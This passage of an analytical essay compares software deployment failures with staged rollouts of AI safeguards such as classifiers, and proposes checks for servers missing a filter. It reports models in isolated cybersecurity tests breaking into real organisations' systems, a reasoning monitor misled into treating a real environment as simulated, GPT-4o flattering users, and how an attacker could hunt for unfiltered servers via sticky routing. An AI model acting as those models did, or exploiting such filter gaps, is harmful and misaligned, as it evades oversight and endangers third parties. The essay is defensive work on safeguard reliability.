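Some tools enforce the last step. In Protocol Buffers, Google's message format, a programmer can mark a deleted field's number as reserved, and a program that reuses it will not compile. Knight reportedly had no spare flags, so it may not have been able to reserve one permanently. It could still have finished the deletion and confirmed it on all eight servers before releasing the programs that used the flag for retail orders.

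Removing old code or data can also cause failures. In February 2026, Cloudflare ran a job to delete unused blocks of internet addresses, but the job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all blocks. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to the service, and the disruption lasted six hours, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Deletions should therefore be rolled out as gradually as additions.

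### Two versions running together

During a staged rollout, old and new versions may exchange messages or read each other's stored data, and testing either version alone will not show whether this is safe.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, examined 123 failures that occurred only because of an upgrade. The failures came from eight widely used open-source systems that store or process data across many machines. They searched the systems' public bug trackers for the word "upgrade", drew cases at random and discarded bugs that a fresh installation of the new version would also have had. At least two researchers examined each case independently.

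About two-thirds of the failures came from incompatible versions. In 60 percent of these, one version could not properly use data that the other had stored. The other 40 percent involved messages between the versions, and Knight's flag was a problem of this kind.

The failures were unusually severe. About 67 percent affected all or most users, compared with 24 percent in an earlier study of failures in general, and 28 percent brought down the whole cluster of machines. Developers caught only 37 percent before release.

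These figures don't measure how often upgrades fail, because bug trackers don't record successful upgrades. Upgrade failures seem to be a small share of all failures, at 7 of the 198 in one earlier random sample. Users may also not report failures they fixed by returning to the old version, which would make the reported cases look worse than average.

Ordinary test tools run one version at a time, so they cannot find these faults. But more than 80 percent of the failures needed only two consecutive versions to appear, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that developers' existing tests could trigger over 70 percent of the failures. Their tool, which runs existing tests during an upgrade, found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. An equivalent test at Knight would have connected the new order-sending programs to the old SMARS and sent a single retail order.

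*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) gives a less optimistic view of existing tests, reporting that the 2021 tool could trigger only a third of the failures in that study. Some faults appear only in a very particular state. After one upgrade of the Cassandra database, for example, a query returned an extra row only if a user had deleted the table's last column and a row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block.

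UpFuzz generates its own tests. Upgrading a system can take minutes, so the tool first looks for unusual stored data and runs the upgrade only when a test seems promising. It found 15 previously unknown faults in how new versions of three storage systems read old data. Six could crash the whole cluster, and four could lose or corrupt data. Because UpFuzz concentrates on stored data, it would not be well suited to finding a reused flag in a message.

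Mixed versions can also mislead the people trying to repair a fault. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare was gradually updating a group of database servers that produced a new file for its bot detection every five minutes. Updated servers produced a file so large that the software reading it failed, while the others still produced a good one. Cloudflare had staged the database change but not the distribution of these files, so both kinds spread rapidly through the whole network, which kept failing and recovering. Because of this pattern, engineers at first suspected an attack (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

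### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's outage resembles Knight's in its timing. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on 29 May the company added a feature to Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to Google's services are authorised and within their quotas. Google released the code one region at a time. Nothing went wrong during the rollout because the new code ran only after a certain kind of change to the quota policies, and nobody made one.

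Two weeks later, someone added a policy that contained blank fields by mistake, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Google had rolled out the code region by region, but the policy activated it everywhere at once.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had a "red button" that could turn off the faulty part without removing the whole program. The button took about 25 minutes to prepare and had reached every region within 40. In some larger regions, the restarting programs then overloaded the database they all needed, because they retried without waiting for random, increasing intervals. The slowest region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

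According to the report, a feature flag would have let Google catch the fault in staging. This is probably true only if the staging tests included a policy with blank fields. Even without such a test, turning the feature on region by region would have confined the crash to the regions where it was on. Google also promised to spread policy data gradually, which would have helped with or without a flag.

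According to Google's account of this outage, every region already had the new code, which failed because of blank fields and missing error handling. That account does not support Han and colleagues, who attribute the outage to a mismatch between the data formats of old and new versions. Better testing of mixed versions would not necessarily have found the fault.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

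Less than three weeks after its November outage, Cloudflare had another, this time set off by a safety control. Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. To inspect larger requests, it began gradually raising a memory limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. An internal testing tool did not support the new limit, so engineers decided to turn the tool off.

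They did this with a kill switch for security rules, which sent its settings to every server within seconds. Cloudflare had used the switch many times, but never on a rule of this type. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but older software on the servers then looked for the rule's result, found nothing and returned an error. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the bug had been there for years and that it affected customers with about 28 percent of the web traffic the company served. Cloudflare's newer software, running alongside the old, handled the same change without trouble.

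Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes, and reversing the setting ended it after about 25 minutes. This rollback was safe, unlike Knight's, because the rest of the system still worked with the earlier setting.

The obvious remedy is to release changes to settings in stages, as carefully as changes to code, and Cloudflare has since done this for most of its internal configuration. Its new system, Snapstone, releases a change gradually, monitors the servers and reverses the change if their condition worsens. A gradual release would have suited the change to the testing tool, which was not urgent. But a kill switch for a runaway order router has to work at once, because every extra minute may cost millions. A firm therefore has to test the switch beforehand, including on the old versions it may have to stop.

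How a program should respond to a failed check also depends on its job. Google and Cloudflare have both decided to let traffic through after some failed checks, since their customers would rather have a service with fewer checks than no service. An order router would usually do better to stop. Cloudflare also makes its software fall back on the last working configuration where possible, but a broker could safely do the same only if that configuration still suited the incoming orders.

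### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Microsoft's outage came from a fault that appeared long after a rollout. In July 2026 the company began installing a Windows change on the servers that connect users to its email service. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's laboratories had missed the defect because they tested with a different mix of traffic and on less powerful machines, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026).

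Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three ordinary conditions that coincided on 12 November: reduced capacity during planned maintenance, extra traffic from the Teams messaging service, and the North American peak. Under this load, some servers stopped responding. The system automatically moved their traffic to healthy servers, which then stopped responding too. More than 80 percent of the servers were down in under two hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

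Moving traffic away from a broken server spread the overload here, although it is normally a good response. A canary release would have caught the defect only if the test group had included the newer machines and carried a load as heavy as November's.

Recovery was slow because Microsoft's usual rollback tools did not work on a change that was months old. Engineers had to prepare a fix that restored the earlier behaviour, and began installing it about 15 hours after the outage started. Waiting traffic overloaded servers as soon as they restarted, so engineers brought them back in batches, beginning with Asia. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

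## What the case implies for staged rollouts of AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a deployed AI model. It is usually software that has to run wherever the model runs. A developer therefore has to install it on many machines, keep it working while the rest of the system changes, and notice any machine that lacks it. Knight missed one of its eight machines. Large AI developers have far more. One of them, Anthropic, discovered in 2026 that a flag had been switching off a safeguard for eleven months.

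### How a filter reaches the traffic

An AI model's filter usually relies on classifiers, programs trained to recognise certain kinds of text. One checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer. If either detects, say, instructions for making a biological weapon, the service withholds the answer. In a summary of its safeguards, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists classifiers that block such uses in real time and more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards). Anthropic also gives some users access to models without these output restrictions, so an unfiltered answer may mean that a server is faulty, or only that the user has an exemption.

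The same model can reach users by many routes. In 2025 Anthropic offered Claude through its own programming interface and the cloud services of Amazon and Google, on three kinds of chip, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A developer with seven routes, three kinds of chip and four versions of a model might have to cover as many as 84 combinations. Employees, outside firms that test models, and contractors who rate a model's answers also use less visible routes.

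Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the company planned to roll out a newer safeguard in stages from autumn 2026. Sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a filter that checks one request at a time will miss it. To detect such patterns, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it introduced Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Many firms, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult. Under the new safeguard, they can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, while automated systems search it and send any warnings to their staff.

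Anthropic planned to introduce the new control in phases and support it on seven access routes. Three parts of it are optional, which allows up to eight configurations. Until the new control is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. This makes the change easier for them but lifts the old control before the new one is in place. In the meantime, Anthropic cannot search those customers' past sessions for patterns, although a filter on individual requests can still run.

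In STAMP's terms, the filter belongs to the lowest of several control loops:

| Controller | What it controls | What it has to be right about | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | Whether a request or answer goes through | How harmful the text is | Later review of past traffic |
| Deployment engineers | Which servers run the filter | Which servers have it now | Reports and tests from each server |
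| Managers | Which models people can use, and by which routes | Whether the safeguards work on every route | Test results, incident reports, outside evaluators |

If one server lacks the filter, the engineers and managers may still believe that it has one. Their decision to offer the model on that server would be safe if that belief were true, but it is unsafe for the same reason as Knight's flagged orders.

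The server that Knight's rollout missed did no harm until other programs began sending it flagged orders. Similarly, a server that misses an AI safeguard's rollout is no more dangerous than before until something else starts to depend on the safeguard. For example, managers may release a more capable model because a new filter exists, or engineers may retire an older filter.

### The chance of reaching an unprotected server

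Suppose seven of eight servers have a filter, and the service sends each request to a server chosen at random. The chance that at least one of ten requests reaches the unfiltered server is 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74 percent. Someone who keeps asking for a forbidden answer will probably get past the filter, even without knowing that one server lacks it.

Testers who send random requests face the same odds. If m of N servers lack the filter, the probability that at least one of n random requests reaches an unfiltered server is 1 − (1 − m/N)^n.

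| Servers | Servers without the filter | Random probes for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks addressed to each server in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 23 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,995 | 1,000 |

Random probes find a common gap quickly but are a poor way to find a gap on a single server. After 1,000 random probes of 1,000 servers, the chance of having reached the one bad server is only 63 percent, because many probes go to servers already tested. Checking each server once is certain to reach it and also finds every other gap, whereas a random search might stop at the first.

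Routing is often not random. Anthropic's was "sticky" in 2025, meaning that once a request had gone to a particular server, later messages would probably go there too. If all ten requests in a conversation stay on one of the eight servers, the chance of reaching the unprotected one falls from 74 to 12.5 percent, but if they do reach it, all ten go unfiltered. The average number of unfiltered requests is 1.25 either way. Sticky routing helps an attacker, who can start new conversations until one reaches the unprotected server and then stay there. It also makes testing less reliable, because a tester could send 2,995 probes in one conversation and examine only one server.

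A test request must also show whether the filter is working on the server it reaches. If a working filter blocks a certain forbidden request 95 percent of the time, sending that request once to each of 1,000 protected servers would make about 50 of them look unprotected. The unprotected server might look protected because the model itself refused the request. A better test would be a harmless phrase that the filter always blocks and the model has no reason to refuse. Antivirus programs have long had a harmless test file for this purpose.

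### Two safeguards that were not working

The closest parallel to Knight is in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. But until April 2026, those classifiers did not check exchanges on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out those the classifiers were meant to stop.

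The cause was a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both the control (blocking) and the feedback about it (logging), so nobody could find the unfiltered requests later without going back to the raw transcripts. As at Knight, a setting had an effect that the people responsible for the system did not know about, although Knight's flag started old code rather than stopping new code.

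Anthropic had also left the platforms out of its first Risk Report, in February 2026, much as Knight had left two of its trading groups out of drafts describing its controls. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) calls the correction quiet.

There is little sign that anyone exploited the gap. Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had sent during those months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though they could have missed misuse in transcripts the model did not flag.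 Anthropic also thinks that discovering this gap makes it more likely that there are similar ones it does not know about, which may be the more worrying finding.

The other failed safeguard was the isolation of some cybersecurity tests. To measure what a model can do, Anthropic runs these tests without its usual filters against hacking, so the test environment has to be cut off from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration left some machines online, and neither the company nor its testing partner knew. The models, which had been told they had no internet access, broke into real organisations' systems.

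In July 2026, Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 test runs. Its fuller assessment, published in September, reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The first search had the same weakness as a check of seven servers out of eight, because it could not find a problem in a place it did not cover.

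The failed isolation only partly explains the incidents. Anthropic first described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but later concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet. Fixing the network connection does not by itself make a model less reckless. The assessment also found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Switching them off was reasonable for the tests, but it left no backup if the isolation failed.

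### Faults in ordinary deployment

In several better-known AI incidents, the developers were changing live systems by the same methods they would use to introduce a filter. That makes these incidents useful here, even though they did not involve a missing safeguard.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16 percent two days later. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. An error in a small share of requests can therefore affect a large share of users.

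Two other faults overlapped with this one. One was exposed when engineers removed a December 2024 workaround that had been hiding it, believing they had fixed the original problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that running one service on three hardware platforms is difficult. The symptoms differed between platforms, and complaints looked random. Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding a model to the affected list on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic has since started running quality tests continuously on the servers that handle users' requests.

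Old code seems to have played a part in an incident at xAI in July 2025, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. According to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to another part of the system had unexpectedly brought in instructions that xAI had already retired. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the retired code.

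If that explanation is complete, Grok's instructions were very like Power Peg in that they were harmless while nothing used them and became active again after a change elsewhere. But the explanation may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users. The three explanations are compatible, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed. This was mainly a fault of deployment, although a working filter on Grok's posts might have limited the damage.

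Staged testing failed to reveal a problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first gave the updated model to a small number of users and compared their reactions. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the test liked it.

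One problem was that OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the trial also measured. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on such a test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and has since promised to add one.

The rollout took place on 24 and 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier model, taking about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The rollback helped because the earlier model still worked with the systems around it.

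A newer case shows how staff can end up testing a different version of a product from the one their customers use. In March 2026, a change to Claude Code was supposed to discard a model's old reasoning once, after a long break in a session, but it kept discarding reasoning for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the fault passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic's remedies include having more staff use the exact public version. Knight reportedly missed its own fault in a similar way, by sending its test orders to a server that had the new code.

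### Requirements for a rollout

Knight's eighth server is a reason to confirm that every server has a safeguard before anything depends on that safeguard. The list of servers should come from the system that routes live traffic, because the installation script's own list may omit the same server the script missed. The list should also include routes for staff, contractors and testing partners. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after the July incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners to verify that an environment is isolated before every evaluation. Verifying each time is better than verifying once, because someone can change a setting between tests.

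Government bodies can help evaluate a safeguard. Anthropic says rigorous testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute has made its systems more secure. But when outside testers examine one copy of a filter, they learn whether that copy works, not whether a contractor's request goes through it.

Knight also gave an old flag a new meaning. Developers should never reuse a flag, least of all one that affects a safeguard. Anthropic's case suggests further precautions. A flag that turns off a filter should work only for named accounts and should expire unless somebody renews it. It should leave logging on, so that there is a record of any exemption given by mistake. The filter should run if the flag is missing or a server does not recognise it.

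Knight's rollback put seven healthy servers back on code that was dangerous with the current orders. Before releasing a safeguard, engineers should therefore test the state they would roll back to, using current models and traffic. Suppose a developer introduces a new filter, then a model that produces images as well as text, and then has to withdraw the filter because of a fault. The earlier filter may read only text, and although it passed its tests at the time, nobody has run it with this model.

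Knight checked orders before they entered its router but did not compare them with what came out. The equivalent check for a filter is to compare the number of answers a service delivers with the number of decisions the filter records. The two should match, apart from known exemptions. The human feedback platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day on average, and their logs contained no filter decisions. A daily comparison of the two totals would have shown the gap on the first day, as long as the answers were counted in a part of the system the flag did not affect.

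The filter could also sign each answer digitally, so that the service could refuse to deliver unsigned ones. Anthropic's security roadmap describes a related prototype that checks that answers come from a specific set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal traffic of this kind and caught one very rare, harmless fault. The filter's signature would show that the filter had run, but not that its decision was right.

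An independent check also needs information that doesn't come from the system it checks. Anthropic tested whether some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the cybersecurity incidents. They would have missed the most worrying one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A check based on a record of network connections would have been harder to mislead in this way.

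The 97 unread emails at Knight are a reason to make a missing safeguard trigger an alarm that somebody must answer. The alert should state the problem plainly, as in "this server is answering requests without the biology filter", because "Filter disabled", like "Power Peg disabled", could sound like a routine report. A fault that stops the filter can also stop its messages, so the alarm has to sound when expected records don't arrive. Anthropic's new monitoring of its internal tests blocks an attempt to probe or escape the environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

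Somebody also needs clear authority to stop the service, which nobody at Knight had. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of internet access, but cutting off paying customers would have been harder. For a public service, a developer should decide beforehand who may close one access route, withdraw one model or stop everything, and how long a filter may be missing before that person has to act. The narrower options matter because staff may hesitate to stop a whole service over one faulty server.

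### Automated rollback

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws a different lesson from Knight. It recommends four controls: checking the deployment on every server, removing dead code, handling alerts in a disciplined way, and "automated rollback". The first three follow from the SEC's findings. The fourth is odd because Knight did roll back, and this made things worse. The book's short account of the accident leaves out the rollback.

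A typical automatic rollback system would have compared the updated servers with the old one. On 1 August the seven updated servers were handling retail orders correctly, so the system might have done nothing. If it had instead reacted to Knight's enormous position by withdrawing the latest release, it would have made the same change Knight's staff made, but faster.

In a better version of the recommendation, an automatic check could have noticed on 27 July, or in the days that followed, that one server lacked the new code, and returned the other seven to the old version. This would have been safe because no retail orders were arriving yet. But Knight would also have had to stop the other programs from sending flagged orders on 1 August, or all eight servers would have run Power Peg from the opening. The useful control holds back the activation until every server is ready, and restoring old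 code is safe only in combination with it.

An automatic rollback could be a good response to an AI filter that suddenly blocks half of all ordinary requests, if the previous filter still covers the models now in service. If there was no previous filter, rolling back leaves the models without one. If a model was released on the understanding that it would have a filter, withdrawing the model or the affected route may be safer than withdrawing the filter.

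### Where the analogy is weak

Knight's error could not go unnoticed for long because its position appeared on a screen, share prices moved, and the exchange called within minutes. A server without a filter still answers ordinary requests normally, so it appears to be working. The gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms lasted about eleven months, compared with Knight's 45 minutes, and neither of the first two hacked organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. For AI systems, a way to detect missing safeguards therefore matters more than a fast kill switch.

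Harm from a gap in AI safeguards is also less certain than it was at Knight, where every flagged order that reached Power Peg produced surplus trades. An unfiltered server does serious harm only if somebody asks for something dangerous, the model provides it, and the person can use it. Most gaps may therefore cause no harm, so a developer can go years without learning of them. But a determined attacker may well look for a gap, whereas nobody was seeking out Knight's eighth server.

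Knight bore most of the loss itself, but if a missing AI safeguard helps someone make a weapon or break into a company, other people suffer most of the damage. A developer's own losses may therefore be a poor guide to how much checking is worthwhile.

Another difference is that staging a safeguard deliberately leaves some traffic unprotected. Knight believed its old servers were safe during the installation, but a developer that puts a filter on 10 percent of its servers knows the other 90 percent have none. Exemptions for trusted users create permanent gaps of the same kind. Filtering everything is therefore unrealistic, and the aim has to be that every unprotected route is listed and has a reason.

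Models also behave less predictably than order routers. An old SMARS server would run Power Peg every time the flag was set, but a model may refuse a dangerous request once and answer it the next time. When Anthropic recreated part of one cybersecurity incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs. A single run would miss behaviour that frequent 70 percent of the time, and ten independent runs would still miss it about three percent of the time. Testing the model's behaviour is therefore a poor way to find out whether a filter is installed, which engineers can check directly on each server.

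### Staging or immediate release

Rolling out a safeguard in stages can limit the harm if the safeguard is faulty, though every day of staging leaves some people unprotected. A faulty filter may block nurses asking about drug doses or biologists asking about ordinary laboratory work, and a fault in its code could take down the whole service. In December 2025, Cloudflare's change to a security tool caused an outage on part of its network.

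As a hypothetical example, suppose a service handles ten million legitimate requests a day, and a faulty filter would wrongly block five percent of them. If staff needed a day to notice the fault, a full rollout would block 500,000 legitimate requests, while starting on one percent of the traffic would block only 5,000. If the filter has a ten percent chance of being faulty, starting small prevents 49,500 wrongful blocks on average.

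Suppose the service also receives ten seriously harmful requests a day that a working filter would stop. If the rollout covers 1 percent of traffic on the first day, 10 percent on the second, 50 percent on the third and all of it from the fourth, the unprotected traffic adds up to 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 2.39 days' worth, so about 24 harmful requests get through. On these figures, staging is the better choice unless letting one harmful request through is more than about 2,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a legitimate one.

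That ratio is far too high for a filter against rude language, so the developer should stage that filter, but the ratio may well be too low for a filter against help with biological weapons. The calculation also assumes that people with harmful requests do not search for the unprotected servers. If they do, the calculation underestimates the harm from staging.

A developer can often avoid the choice. It can first run the filter on all traffic without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked. This reveals most of the wrongful blocks without disrupting users, though it gives no protection in the meantime. With a new model, the developer can install the filter on every server, confirm that it is there, and only then let people use the model, starting with a few. Access to the model is then staged, but the filter covers all use from the first day. Early users may still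 run into a faulty filter, but they are few and have lost nothing they relied on.

That option is not available when a model is already in wide use and somebody discovers a new danger. If the possible harm is grave, the developer should release a filter everywhere at once, accept that it will block too much, and narrow it later. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter for Fable 5 in this way, although that filter had been in place since the model's launch. The original version blocked many harmless questions about biology. With advice from internal and external experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter should allow, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The new version blocks many fewer harmless questions.
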